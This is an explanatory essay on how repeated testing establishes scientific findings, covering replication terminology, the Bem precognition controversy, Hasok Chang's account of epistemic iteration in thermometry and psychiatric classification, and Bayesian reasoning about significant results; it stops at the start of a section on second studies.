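# Epistemic Iteration: How Repeated Testing Establishes Scientific Findings

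## What a single study reports and the three ways to check it

Epistemic iteration is the philosopher Hasok Chang's term for using an imperfect body of knowledge to produce results that then refine or correct it. In the empirical sciences, much of this work consists of checking published claims. Other researchers rerun the analysis, repeat the experiment with new people, try it in another country or build a better instrument. Some claims pass these checks and become established findings, which later work may rely on without retesting them. Others turn out to be weaker than first reported, hold only under narrow conditions, or fail altogether.

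Concern about how well this process works grew sharply after 2011. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reproducibility of Scientific Results* cites a 2016 *Nature* poll in which 52% of the scientists surveyed believed that science faced a "replication crisis".

### One experiment and its numbers

In an invented example, a psychologist suspects that a short walk before studying helps people remember. She recruits 100 students, and a computer randomly assigns 50 to walk for ten minutes and 50 to sit in a chair for ten minutes. Everyone then studies a list of 40 words and writes down as many as they can remember. The walkers recall 22 words on average, and the sitters recall 20. Within each group, the scores have a standard deviation (their typical distance from the average) of 5 words.

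She makes the general claim that walking before study improves memory, but she tested it on 100 students at one university, using one word list. The statistics in her paper help a reader judge how far the sample supports the claim.

The effect size is how large the difference is, here 2 words. Dividing it by the standard deviation gives the standardised difference, d = 2/5 = 0.4, which allows comparison with studies that used other tests. Researchers in some fields prefer a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1; the same result is an r of about 0.20.

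Two groups of students would usually differ a little even if walking did nothing, because random assignment rarely splits good memorisers exactly evenly. With 50 people per group, chance alone typically moves the difference between the averages by about 1 word (the standard error, 5 × √(1/50 + 1/50)). The psychologist found a difference of 2 words, twice that amount. Her p-value, the probability of data at least as extreme as hers if there were no effect, is 0.048. By convention a result with p below 0.05 is "statistically significant", so her finding is just strong enough to publish. The p-value is not the probability that walking has no effect. To work that out, she would also need the prior probability, which is how likely the claim was to be true before she ran the study.

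A confidence interval shows the uncertainty better. Her 95% interval runs from 0.02 to 3.98 words. If she repeated the study many times, about 95% of intervals built this way would contain the true difference. Her data are therefore compatible with a benefit of almost four words and with one too small to notice.

She can make two kinds of error. The first is a false positive, which is a significant result where no effect exists. At the 0.05 threshold, about 5 in 100 studies of a useless treatment will produce one. The second is missing a real effect. Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. If walking truly adds 2 words, her design has a power of about 51%, so a colleague who repeated it flawlessly would miss the effect almost half the time. Raising the power to 80%, a common target, would take about 100 students in each group.

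### Reproduction, robustness and replication

The clearest current definitions of the three ways to check a study come from SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a programme funded by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency in which 865 researchers examined claims from the social and behavioural sciences. *Nature* published its three main papers in April 2026, one on each check.

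Reproduction means running the same analysis on the same data to see whether it gives the reported result. A colleague who runs the psychologist's code on the same spreadsheet should get 22, 20 and 0.048. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences* that even sceptical readers ordinarily take the reported numbers for granted. But coding mistakes, transcription errors and poor record keeping do occur, and nobody can look for them unless the data are available.

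A result is robust if it holds up under other defensible analyses of the same data. Competent analysts will differ on whether to count a misspelt word as remembered, how to treat the student who walked for only six minutes, and whether to adjust the comparison for age. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel and colleagues (2026) therefore had at least five analysts independently reanalyse each study in their sample.

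Replication means testing the same claim with data not used in the original study. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner and colleagues, 2026) includes both new data and existing records that the original researchers never used. Tyner and colleagues add that no replication is exact, and give the example of a 2009 American study that used President Obama as a stimulus. A team repeating it today could show Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. The right choice depends on which feature of Obama mattered to the original claim, which is a question of theory. Researchers who call a new study a replication are therefore assuming that it tests the same thing as the original, and they can be mistaken.

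A direct replication follows the original procedure as closely as possible, using the same walk and word list with new students. A conceptual replication changes the procedure or measure to test the underlying idea, perhaps by replacing the walk with cycling and the word list with a memorised route.

A result that passes one check may fail another. If chance put the better memorisers among the walkers, every rerun of the psychologist's code will show the same 2-word difference, and most sensible reanalyses will show a similar one, but a repeat of the study with new participants may not.

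### The same words in other fields

Researchers have used these terms in contradictory ways. *Terminologies for Reproducible Research* (Barba, 2018) traces the phrase "reproducible research" to the geophysicist Jon Claerbout, whose Stanford group presented it at a 1992 meeting. Claerbout wanted colleagues to be able to regenerate every figure in a paper with a single command. In 2006, the biostatistician Roger Peng and co-authors reserved "replication" for independent studies with new data, and many fields followed. In 2009, a machine learning workshop paper swapped the meanings of "reproducibility" and "replication", with little justification beyond its author finding the swap reasonable, and others copied it. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main learned society in computing, adopted the swapped meanings for the badges it awards to papers, then reversed them in 2020 to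 match the rest of science (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*, ACM, 2020).

Psychology has used these terms no more consistently. The Center for Open Science, the non-profit organisation that coordinated much of SCORE, ran several "Reproducibility Projects" even though they collected new data, and its *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) calls the situation "kind of a mess". Some researchers, particularly in political science, say "replication" for everything. It is safest to ignore the label and check whether anyone collected or found new data.

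### Where the error can come from

A wrong result can have quite ordinary causes, and the three checks differ in which ones they can catch.

| Source of error | How it might arise in the walking experiment | Check that can expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Clerical slips | The software gives the walkers 21 words; the psychologist types 22 | Reproduction |
| Analysts' choices | The difference is significant only after she drops three slow walkers | Robustness |
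| Chance | The better memorisers happened to land among the walkers | Replication with new students |
| Flawed procedure | The assistant scoring the lists knows who walked and forgives the walkers' misspellings | Replication with different scoring or staff |
| Fraud | She invents the data | Replication by an independent team |
| Selective publication | Other laboratories found nothing and never wrote it up | Replications that reach print whatever they find |
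| Unusual setting | Walking helps only students who have sat in lectures all morning | Replication with other people and places |

Analysts do the most damage with choices they make after seeing the data. Suppose walking doesn't affect memory and the psychologist records five unrelated measures of memory. The chance that at least one gives a p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. If she reports only that one, her paper will show an ordinary p-value, such as 0.03, and readers can't tell that she tried four others. Trying several analyses and reporting the one that reaches significance is called p-hacking. It isn't necessarily dishonest, since each choice can look reasonable when she makes it.

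Publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often than null ones, affects the literature as a whole. When Tyner and colleagues extracted claims from 200 papers without regard to whether the results were significant, they estimated that 2,747 of 3,066, or 89.6%, were. The bias also inflates effect sizes. In the walking experiment, a difference must be at least about 1.98 words to reach significance. If the true benefit is 1 word and 20 laboratories run the study, three or four of them will get a significant result, and each of those will report a benefit about twice the real one or larger. If only these papers are published, the literature will look unanimous but overstate the benefit. Reproducing any of them would succeed, and so would not reveal the overstatement.

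Replication can therefore do several different jobs, and Schmidt (2009), in *Shall we really do it again?*, classified replications by the job. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lays out the scheme, a replication can control for sampling error (the chance make-up of one sample), control for artefacts of the procedure, control for fraud, test whether the result generalises to other populations, or test the hypothesis behind the experiment. What the replicator should change depends on the purpose:

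- To rule out sampling error, recruit new participants and hold everything else as close to the original as possible.
- To rule out an artefact, change the setting and the way of measuring the outcome, and keep the instructions and the recruitment. The same design guards against fraud.
- To test generality, recruit a different kind of participant.
- To test the underlying hypothesis, change the instructions, the setting and the measure together.

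Schmidt uses the term "conceptual replication" only for tests of the underlying hypothesis and treats the rest as variants of direct replication. In practice the two overlap, because nobody can hold everything else constant. The scheme still explains why a single replication seldom settles a dispute, because a study designed to rule out a lucky sample does little to address the concern that the word list produced the result.

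### Precognition and the start of the present concern

In medicine, John Ioannidis argued in 2005 that most published research findings are false. In psychology, the usual starting point is a paper on extrasensory perception by Daryl Bem, a social psychologist at Cornell University. Bem took familiar psychological effects and reversed the order of events, measuring people's responses before the event that was supposed to influence them. *Feeling the Future* (Bem, 2011) reported nine such experiments with more than 1,000 participants. Eight gave significant results, and the mean effect size was d = 0.22. In the first, students guessed which of two curtains hid a picture before the computer had chosen the side. They were right 53.1% of the time when the picture was erotic and 49.8% of the time when it was not. In the ninth, students took a surprise recall test on 48 words, and the computer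 then picked half the words at random for them to practise. The students had apparently recalled more of the words they later practised than of the other words.

The paper used psychology's ordinary methods and passed peer review at the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, one of the field's leading journals. Either people can sense the future, or those methods could produce a long run of positive results for an effect that doesn't exist. If the methods were at fault, psychologists also had to question their less exotic findings, which relied on the same methods.

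Critics found that several of the errors above could have affected Bem's experiments. Effects tended to be larger in the smaller samples, as would be expected if a researcher stops collecting data once the result looks good. Bem had described a minimum of 100 participants per experiment, but the ninth experiment, which had the largest effect (d = 0.42), had 50. The person correcting misspelt answers in that experiment could also see which words had been practised, though Bem replied that the corrections made very little difference.

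*Failing the Future* (Ritchie, Wiseman and French, 2012) repeated Bem's ninth experiment at three British universities, with 50 participants at each. The researchers registered their plans in advance, used Bem's own software with a few words anglicised, and had misspellings judged by raters who did not know which words had been practised. They followed the original closely because its defenders could have blamed a failure on any difference in procedure. All three attempts failed to reproduce Bem's result. The 150 participants together did slightly worse on the practised words than on the others (p = 0.83), although the combined studies had 99.92% power to detect an effect as large as Bem's.

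The replicators had trouble publishing this result. *Replication, replication, replication* (2012), their own account, reports that the journal that had printed Bem's paper declined theirs without review because it published no replications, successful or unsuccessful. The editor suggested adding something new. A couple of other submissions failed quickly. The *British Journal of Psychology* did send the paper out for review, and one of its two reviewers objected that sceptical experimenters might have influenced the outcome. When the editors asked for a fourth study run by a believer in psychic powers, the three replicators withdrew the paper and submitted it to *PLoS ONE*, which published it in March 2012. Later retellings often wrongly have every journal rejecting it as unoriginal. The first refusal alone illustrates publication bias, since a journal that publishes no replications cannot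 use them to correct findings it has already published.

The original journal relented within months and accepted *Correcting the Past*, in which Galak, LeBoeuf and colleagues (2012) reported seven more experiments, with 3,289 participants, that also failed to find the recall effect. Bem did not concede. In *Feeling the future*, Bem, Tressoldi and colleagues (2016) statistically combined the results of 90 experiments from 33 laboratories in a meta-analysis and argued that they supported precognition. In *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science*, Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues (2023) then repeated the curtain experiment under a protocol that 15 proponents and 14 opponents of Bem's interpretation had agreed on beforehand. Participants guessed right 49.89% of the time.

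### What "established" asks for

*Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol* (Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues, 2025) reports the latest three runs of the curtain experiment. The first study found no precognition, but an unplanned look at the data suggested that people guessed slightly worse than chance. The team predicted the same effect for a second study of 127,000 trials and found it, with 49.65% of guesses correct (p = 0.013). In a third study of 217,800 trials, 50.07% were correct, and the effect was gone. The team consider a false positive the more plausible explanation. Without the third study, this surprising effect would have looked confirmed, because it had been predicted in advance and then found in a large new sample.

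The psychologist Rolf Zwaan and colleagues write that a single observation becomes scientific evidence when others can reproduce the procedures and replicate the finding. That is a reasonable minimum for evidence, but an established finding must meet a higher standard because other people may rely on it in their own work. If the benefit of walking were established, a school could design a timetable around it, or a neuroscientist could look for its mechanism, without first taking a year to find out whether it exists.

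An established finding can still be false, and it can lose that status in light of later evidence. Goodman, Fanelli and Ioannidis (2016), in *What does research reproducibility mean?*, warn that using "reproducibility" and related terms as substitutes for truth can cause misunderstandings. The Center for Open Science likewise treats a credible finding as one that is worth taking seriously but may turn out to be wrong. Publication, fame and citations, all of which Bem's paper acquired within a year or two, do not make a finding established. The invented walking study, with its single sample and p-value of 0.048, gives other psychologists a reason to repeat the experiment.

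## Hasok Chang's account of how inquiry corrects its own starting point

Anyone who repeats the walking experiment assumes that the number of words a student writes down measures memory. Chang, who teaches history and philosophy of science at the University of Cambridge, wanted to know how scientists come to trust a measure when they have nothing better to check it against. His 2004 book *Inventing Temperature* draws its answer from the history of the thermometer.

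### The circle in thermometry

A mercury thermometer works because mercury expands as it warms. To mark evenly spaced degrees on the glass, its maker must assume that mercury expands by the same amount for every degree. Testing this assumption by plotting the mercury's volume against the true temperature would require a thermometer that is already trustworthy. A good theory of heat might predict how mercury expands, but physicists need trustworthy thermometers to test such a theory. Chang recalls in The HPS Podcast's *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'* that these two circular problems left him "completely stuck", and that epistemic iteration was his way out.

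*Inventing Temperature*, a set of NYU course notes on Chang's book of the same name, describes the general form of what Chang calls the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means "to do with laws"). Scientists want to know a quantity X that they cannot observe directly, so they infer it from an observable quantity Y, using a law X = f(Y). To discover f by experiment, they would need the values of both X and Y, but they have only the values of Y.

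The choice of liquid affected a thermometer's readings. Suppose a maker fills three thermometers with mercury, alcohol and water, marks each one 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water, and divides each scale evenly. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol thermometer reads 44 and the water thermometer reads 26.

In 1772 the Genevan naturalist Jean-André De Luc tried to find the best liquid for thermometers by mixing hot and cold water. Equal amounts at 0° and 100° should give 50°, so the best thermometer is the one that reads closest to 50° in the mixture. De Luc used a scale on which water boils at 80°. In a mixture he calculated to be at 40°, mercury read 38.6°, alcohol 33.7° and water 19.2°, so he chose mercury. His calculation assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at every temperature. The chemist John Dalton denied this and held that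 the mixtures were hotter than De Luc had calculated, while a rival theory of heat, set out by René-Just Haüy, implied that they were cooler. Settling the disagreement required measuring how much heat water absorbs at different temperatures, which itself required a reliable thermometer.

### Foundations, coherence and iteration

Philosophers have two traditional answers to circles of this kind. One is foundationalism, which holds that some beliefs justify themselves and that all other justified beliefs rest on these. In thermometry the natural candidate is the feeling of hot and cold, but a simple test shows that this feeling can mislead. If a person holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold water for a while, then puts both into the same bucket of lukewarm water, it feels cold to the first hand and warm to the second. Chang sees no better candidate. He points out that Descartes had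 to appeal to God to secure his certainty, and that scientists who give up both that guarantee and infallible intuition have nothing certain left to build on.

Coherentists hold that no belief justifies itself, and that beliefs are justified by belonging to a system whose parts support one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* notes that most modern coherentists do not think coherence also makes a belief true. A familiar objection is that errors can support one another too. When the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of furnaces by how much pieces of clay shrank, his critics preferred other methods, such as timing how long a hot object took to cool. In a passage quoted in the NYU notes, Chang judges that each of these methods was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was their agreement with one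 another.

Chang is a coherentist of a kind, but he thinks coherentism is valuable only "as a philosophy of progress, rather than justification". A coherent system gives scientists a starting point from which to look for improvements. He defines epistemic iteration as a process in which people create "successive stages of knowledge, each building on the preceding one", to advance certain epistemic goals, such as greater precision or wider scope. They may well suspect from the outset that their initial system is imperfect. They don't have to justify every step individually, as long as each stage leads to an improved one.

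### From the hand to absolute temperature

The first temperature instruments were thermoscopes, glass tubes without numbers in which a liquid rose and fell. People accepted them because the liquid usually rose when they felt warmer and fell when they felt colder, but then began to use them to correct those same feelings. Someone who shivers while the liquid stays still may conclude that he has a fever, not that the room has turned cold. Scientists came to trust the thermoscope over the sensations that had first supported it because it was more consistent. Lukewarm water feels warm to a hand that has been in cold water and cool to a hand that has been in hot water, but the thermoscope gives a single reading.

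Investigators needed fixed points, situations that always have the same temperature, to put numbers on the tube. Boiling water was an awkward choice because water containing little dissolved air can rise well above its usual boiling temperature before it bubbles, an effect called superheating. According to the NYU notes, ordinary water with its air still in it boils normally in a slightly dirty or rough vessel, and the English chemist Henry Cavendish advised exposing the thermometer only to the steam. Investigators adjusted what they meant by "the boiling point" until it was steady enough to calibrate an instrument.

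By the 1840s the choice of thermometer was still open. The French physicist Henri Victor Regnault set theories of heat aside and asked only for what he called comparability. If a type of thermometer is accurate, all thermometers of that type must at least agree with one another in the same situation. Mercury thermometers did not, because the glass expands as well as the mercury, and different kinds of glass expand differently. Regnault's results include these readings, in degrees Celsius:

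| Air thermometer | Mercury in Choisy-le-Roi crystal | Mercury in ordinary glass |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150.40 | 149.80 |
| 250 | 253.00 | 250.05 |
| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 |

Air thermometers, which measure temperature by the pressure of the air inside them, did far better. Regnault filled two of them with air of different densities, and up to about 340°C their readings never differed by more than 0.3 degrees.

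Regnault's test assumes what Chang calls the principle of single value, that a real physical property has no more than one definite value in a given situation. Neither logic nor experience can prove this principle. But Regnault's test required almost no assumptions about heat itself, unlike De Luc's, so Regnault's critics had less to dispute.

Regnault had discredited mercury thermometers, but he had to use them inside the air apparatus he built to replace them. They measured the temperature of the air in some thin tubes. Chang defends this on the grounds that the tubes held little air, mercury was accurate enough at the temperatures involved, and the apparatus should be judged by whether its final readings agreed.

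Agreement among Regnault's air thermometers did not prove that air expands evenly with temperature. When he compared an air thermometer with one containing a gaseous sulphur compound, the two differed by almost 3 degrees near 320°C. If the sulphur thermometers had also agreed among themselves, he could not have chosen between the two gases by comparability alone. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* points out that he could always have varied something else. He therefore had to judge for himself when he had tested enough.

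William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, wanted a temperature scale that did not depend on air or any other substance. In 1854 he defined one using an imaginary engine that runs without friction or waste, taking in heat Q₁ at a high temperature T₁ and giving out heat Q₂ at a lower temperature T₂. He set the ratio of the temperatures equal to the ratio of the heats, T₁/T₂ = Q₁/Q₂. Nobody can build this engine. A thermometer containing an "ideal" gas would give the same scale, but no real gas is ideal.

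Thomson and James Joule therefore measured how far real gases depart from the ideal. They forced gas through a narrow opening, which would leave the temperature of an ideal gas unchanged but generally cools a real one slightly. From the cooling they calculated corrections. At 300 degrees above melting ice on the absolute scale, for example, an air thermometer should read about 299.6. Hugh Callendar and Henri Louis Le Chatelier later made the procedure explicitly iterative, and the NYU notes set out the steps:

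1. Treat the reading of the air thermometer as if it were the absolute temperature T.
2. Use it, with the Joule-Thomson results, to estimate φ in the gas law pv = (1 − φ)RT, where p is pressure, v is volume, R is a constant and φ is the gas's departure from the ideal.
3. Recalibrate the air thermometer with this law.
4. Repeat, using the corrected temperatures.

The second step is circular, because it uses uncorrected temperatures to work out the correction. This does little harm because φ is only about a thousandth. The estimate was φ = 0.001173(p/p₀)(T₀/T)³, where p₀ is standard pressure and T₀ is the melting point of ice. If the temperature used in step 2 is wrong by 0.1%, the recalculated temperature changes by three or four parts in a million.

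Joule and Thomson stopped after one correction because it was so small. Chang thinks that in principle they needed to show that the corrections keep shrinking for each gas, and that thermometers containing different gases converge on the same values, since absolute temperature is not supposed to depend on the gas.

### Enrichment, self-correction and respect for tradition

Chang divides progress from iteration into enrichment and self-correction. In enrichment, scientists keep the system they began with and refine it, as they did when they added numbers to the thermoscope. In self-correction, they change the system's content, as they did when they came to trust the thermoscope over the hand where the two disagreed. Chang compares self-correction to having to wear his scratched glasses to see the scratches on them. The meaning of a concept can change in the same way. Atoms were indivisible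 by definition well into the nineteenth century, but the atoms of twentieth-century physics can be split.

For Chang, inquiry progresses when it increases any quality that scientists generally recognise as an epistemic virtue. Several philosophers have listed such virtues, and Thomas Kuhn's list is accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Scientists can assess these without first knowing the truth, but they can disagree about which matters most, and Chang has no formula for weighing one against another.

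Chang's principle of respect requires scientists to begin by affirming an existing system of knowledge, because they have nowhere else to begin. This makes iteration conservative, but a researcher can still leave the tradition in which she trained, accept only part of it, or take it in a different direction from her colleagues. Chang calls the result "pluralistic traditionalism". He distinguishes it from relativism in *Intervista a Hasok Chang*, an interview that Campaner and Cerri recorded in December 2025. He says that a relativist accepts anything, whereas a pluralist looks at the plausible alternatives and keeps "a reasonable number of them in play".

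### The mixing vessel

The instrument maker Daniel Gabriel Fahrenheit faced a small version of the circle when he mixed liquids at different temperatures. The vessel has its own temperature, so it warms or cools the mixture. Fahrenheit could have prevented this by first bringing the vessel to the mixture's final temperature, but that was what he wanted to measure. Chang, who took up the case again in *Scientific Progress* (2007), suggests starting with the vessel at a temperature halfway between those of the two liquids, measuring the mixture, then setting the vessel to that reading and repeating with fresh liquids.

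In an invented example, liquid A has a heat capacity (the heat needed to warm it by one degree) of 1.0 and starts at 60°, and liquid B has a heat capacity of 0.5 and starts at 30°. Mixed on their own, they would settle at the average of their starting temperatures weighted by heat capacity, (1.0 × 60 + 0.5 × 30)/1.5 = 50°. A vessel with a heat capacity of 0.3 and a starting temperature of V changes the final temperature to (75 + 0.3V)/1.8.

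| Round | Vessel starts at | Mixture reads | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.00° | 49.17° | 0.83° |
| 2 | 49.17° | 49.86° | 0.14° |
| 3 | 49.86° | 49.98° | 0.02° |

The vessel accounts for 0.3 of the total heat capacity of 1.8, or one sixth, so each round reduces the error to a sixth of its previous size. A poor first guess therefore delays the result only slightly. Starting the vessel at 0° gives 41.67°, 48.61° and 49.77° in the first three rounds.

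Now suppose that the thermometer always reads 2° too high, and that the experimenter also uses it to set the temperatures of the liquids and the vessel. The liquids are really at 58° and 28°, and without the vessel they would settle at 48°. The readings are still 49.17, 49.86 and 49.98. Further rounds bring them arbitrarily close to 50 but do not reduce the 2° error. To find the error, the experimenter would have to compare the thermometer with a different one. Repeating a psychological study many times with one flawed questionnaire has the same weakness.

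Chang took his inspiration from iteration in mathematics. Newton's method is a standard example. To solve f(x) = 0, a mathematician guesses a value of x and repeatedly replaces it with x − f(x)/f′(x), where f′ is the slope of the curve. For x² − 2 = 0, whose positive solution is the square root of 2, a first guess of 1 leads to 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.4142. The method can fail if the first guess is poor. For x³ − 2x + 2 = 0, a first guess of 0 makes the values alternate between 0 and 1 forever, although a first guess of −2 leads quickly to the solution near −1.77.

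The equation fixes the target in advance, and anyone can check an answer by substituting it into the equation. The vessel example resembles Newton's method because its target is also fixed, since the two liquids would settle at 50° whatever the experimenter did, and because one rule governs every step. The history of thermometry had neither a fixed target nor a rule. "Temperature" went from meaning what the hand feels to meaning a ratio of heats in an imaginary engine, and no formula took scientists from the thermoscope to the thermometer. Chang admits that he has left this step vague and would like someone to work it out. He also accepts that iteration may lead nowhere, as in the alchemists' pursuit of gold. Researchers then have to go back and find a new starting point.

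### Whether progress needs truth

Without a fixed target, it is hard to say what makes one thermometer better than another. Chang accepts that truth may be the ultimate aim of science, but "it cannot serve as a usable criterion of judgement", because nobody can compare a thermometer's reading with the temperature itself. He makes a bolder claim about absolute temperature. Its real values "only come into being as a result of a successful operationalization", meaning they do not exist until scientists have tied the abstract concept to things they can do and measure.

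Scientific realists want more than this, because they think successful science describes a world independent of human interests. In *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, Isaac (2019) accepts Chang's history but uses two features of successful measurement to defend a modest realism.

The first is convergence between methods that make different assumptions. In the early twentieth century Jean Perrin calculated Avogadro's number, the number of particles in a mole of a substance, from the jiggling of small grains in a liquid. Robert Millikan obtained it from the electric charge on drops of oil, where the same jiggling only interfered with his measurements. Others used the radiation from hot bodies and the blue of the sky. They agreed on the number, which none of them had assumed. They had all assumed that matter consists of particles, however, so their agreement does not prove that it does.

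The second is precision. When an animal or a planet does not fit a classification, scientists can redraw the categories, as astronomers did with Pluto. They cannot do this with numbers, because the distance between 49 and 50 is the same whatever they decide about temperature. Repeated readings will move closer together only if the world is stable where they measure it. Millikan had Avogadro's number to four significant figures by 1911, and by 2014 physicists had it to at least nine. Isaac concludes that such values represent fixed points in the world, which will survive even if the theories about them change.

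The argument is strong for Avogadro's number and weaker for early thermometry. The biased thermometer in the mixing vessel was also precise, so the argument has to rest mostly on convergence, but Regnault's air thermometers all relied on the expansion of air. Skow, in *Does Temperature have a Metric Structure?*, also argues that physicists had only weak reasons to think that temperature has meaningful intervals, and not merely an order from colder to hotter, until they could explain it by the statistics of moving particles. If he is right, they had been measuring temperature precisely for decades before they had a strong reason to believe in the intervals that Isaac's realism requires.

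Isaac's criteria are compatible with Chang's account of how scientists judge a new instrument, since scientists can check convergence and precision without first knowing the truth. Isaac and Chang disagree about what scientists may infer when an instrument meets these criteria. Chang has since moved somewhat closer to the realists. In the Bologna interview he says that people invented the concept of temperature, that its long success has shown it to be coherent, and that "there is something real and objective behind that concept". He now calls a theory true if people can rely on it in activities that fit together and achieve their aims, a standard he calls operational coherence. El Mawas (2021), in *Probing 'operational coherence' in Hasok Chang's pragmatic realism*, doubts that this notion, as Chang has defined it, can replace truth as a guide for research.

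### Psychiatric diagnosis

Chang based his account on thermometry, and others have since extended it from measurement to classification. Papale (2024) makes the general case for this extension in *From the philosophy of measurement to the philosophy of classification*. In the most ambitious application, the psychiatrist Kendler (2009) applied epistemic iteration to the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), which sets out the American Psychiatric Association's definitions of mental illnesses, in *An historical framework for psychiatric nosology*.

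Kendler begins by showing how much accident shaped the manual. Its fourth edition singled out schizophrenic patients who hear voices commenting on what they do or talking to each other. Psychiatrists in Heidelberg had emphasised these symptoms in the 1930s. One of them, Willy Mayer-Gross, was Jewish and fled to London in 1933, where he influenced the psychiatrists whose ideas shaped a standard British interview. The American psychiatrist Robert Spitzer read about the interview, admired its reliability and adopted the symptoms. Kendler imagines rerunning history a thousand times. He expects that the periodic table would reappear each time, but is much less sure that schizophrenia or narcissistic personality disorder would.

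He is reassured by what he sees as iteration's "capacity to get to the real solution regardless of the starting point". He argues that psychiatrists will reach that solution as long as every revision of the manual improves on the last.

This is a stronger claim than Chang makes. Newton's method can cycle forever without reaching a solution if it starts from a bad guess, and Kendler concedes in a footnote that iteration will not work for psychiatry if its present categories are radically wrong. Steady improvement can also stop too early, at a local minimum, which here means a classification that any small change would make worse even though a very different one would be better. When psychiatrists raised this problem with Chang at a conference in Copenhagen, he told them not to "knock local minima so much", because any stable classification is worth something and there may be several good ones.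 That answer won't satisfy anyone who, unlike a pluralist, is looking for the one correct classification.

Refinement can keep a poor measure in place. Thompson (2023), in *Path-Dependence in Measurement*, examines questionnaires about people's experience of racial discrimination, which focus more on treatment by other individuals than on institutions. Researchers refine and validate such questionnaires in ways that favour the existing ones, so they may never develop a scale that would serve some purposes better. Thompson's remedy, which goes against the spirit of the principle of respect, is to scrutinise the first definition of the concept instead of taking it for granted.

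Kendler requires psychiatrists to agree on what counts as evidence of improvement, such as whether an illness runs in families, how it develops and how it responds to treatment. If rival schools take turns rewriting the manual to suit their own theories, it will swing back and forth without improving. He expects "wobbly iterations", with small shifts of emphasis that slow progress without stopping it. The American Psychiatric Association's guide for people proposing changes to the manual now includes a version of his list of evidence. According to *The DSM validation method and its decision points*, the guide gives six items high priority without explaining why, so the agreement Kendler asks for is still incomplete.

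In thermometry, physicists let objective measures overrule subjective ones, and they could safely ignore how warm a room feels. *AI ethics in computational psychiatry* warns that schizophrenia researchers who do the same may neglect aspects of patients' conscious experience, which is part of what they set out to understand.

### How iteration differs from replication

A psychologist who replicates the walking experiment with new students is testing whether walking improves recall, and she accepts the word list, the scoring rules and the significance threshold. Chang's iteration also revises the standards of testing. In this example, the psychologist would discover by using the word list that it measures memory poorly, replace it, and then reconsider the earlier results. Calling a series of replications "epistemic iteration" therefore extends the term beyond what Chang described.

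Measurement in psychology involves the same circle as thermometry. Gustav Fechner, who tried to measure the strength of sensations in the nineteenth century, had no independent way to check his scale. Luchetti (2024), in *Epistemic circularity and measurement validity in quantitative psychology*, shows that Fechner relied on the simplifying assumption that all people share the same physiology, and regards his work as the first successful step in a longer process. Replication does not automatically supply the later steps. As *Replication and the Establishment of Scientific Truth* observes, a result can replicate and still support a false conclusion if the measure does not capture what it is meant to. Scientists also cannot always tell whether a replication was competent without looking at its result, a circle known as the experimenter's regress.

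Researchers can repeat an experiment hundreds of times without the kind of iteration Chang describes. In the dictator game, one participant receives some money and decides how much to give to another. In the ultimatum game, the other participant can refuse the offer, and then neither gets anything. Some researchers treat the games as measures of altruism or fairness, and the philosopher Francesco Guala has compared the ultimatum game to a "social thermometer". Jiménez-Buedo (2026) argues in *Measurement in the Ultimatum and Dictator Games* that the comparison fails. A 2011 meta-analysis of 445 studies called the amount given in the dictator game "generosity" without explaining what that meant. Other researchers have used the same game to study ethnic bias, or the effect of a picture of eyes on the wall. Their results can show that a change in the game affects how much people give, but hardly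 anyone has used them to work out what giving measures.

Participants gave less when experimenters let them hide their choices, and many took money when the rules also allowed taking. Few researchers now say that the game measures pure altruism, and the common view is that people respond to what they think the situation calls for. This looks like a first round of self-correction, in which results from the game changed how researchers understand it. Jiménez-Buedo replies that researchers who want to know about norms still have to ask participants about them in questionnaires, so the game has not become a measure of norms either.

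The dispute over Bem's precognition experiments went further, because it cast doubt on psychology's methods as well as his claim. Some psychologists later began registering their plans in advance and hiding the experimental conditions from the people scoring the answers. They were changing the standards by which they would judge the next claim, which is much closer to what Chang means by iteration.

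## How far one result, and then a second, should change belief

The psychologist in the walking experiment has a p-value of 0.048 and wants to know how likely it is that walking improves memory. To estimate this, she also needs to know how plausible the idea was beforehand and how often a study like hers detects a real effect. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, combined these quantities to argue that most claimed findings in medicine are wrong. His critics accept the basic formula but dispute the numbers he put into it.

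### From a significant result to a probability

If psychologists test 1,000 ideas and 100 of them are true, the prior probability that an idea is true is 10%. Suppose every study has a power of 80% and uses the usual 5% threshold. Of the 100 true ideas, 80 give a significant result. Of the 900 false ones, 45 do so by chance. Of the 125 significant results, 80, or 64%, are therefore right. One significant result has raised the probability from 10% to 64%, which is well below the 95% that readers might infer from a 5% threshold.

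With α for the threshold, the general formula is:

probability of being true = (prior × power) / (prior × power + (1 − prior) × α)

Ioannidis writes it in terms of R, the ratio of true to false ideas among those that a field tests. A significant finding is more likely true than false only if power × R is greater than α. In a letter about the paper, Pauker (2005), in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*, pointed out that odds make the calculation simpler:

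odds after the study = odds before the study × (power / α)

A prior of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The study's result multiplies those odds by 0.80/0.05 = 16, giving 16 to 9, which is 64% again. Statisticians call this multiplier a Bayes factor. It is the probability of the result if the idea is true, divided by the probability if the idea is false.

A hypothesis with a low prior probability can remain unlikely even after a respectable study finds a significant result. Ioannidis imagines a search through 100,000 genetic variants for the ten or so that affect the risk of schizophrenia. With 60% power, the researchers find six of the ten, along with about 5,000 variants that reach significance by chance. Each significant variant therefore has about a 0.12% probability of affecting the risk.

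### Adding a second study

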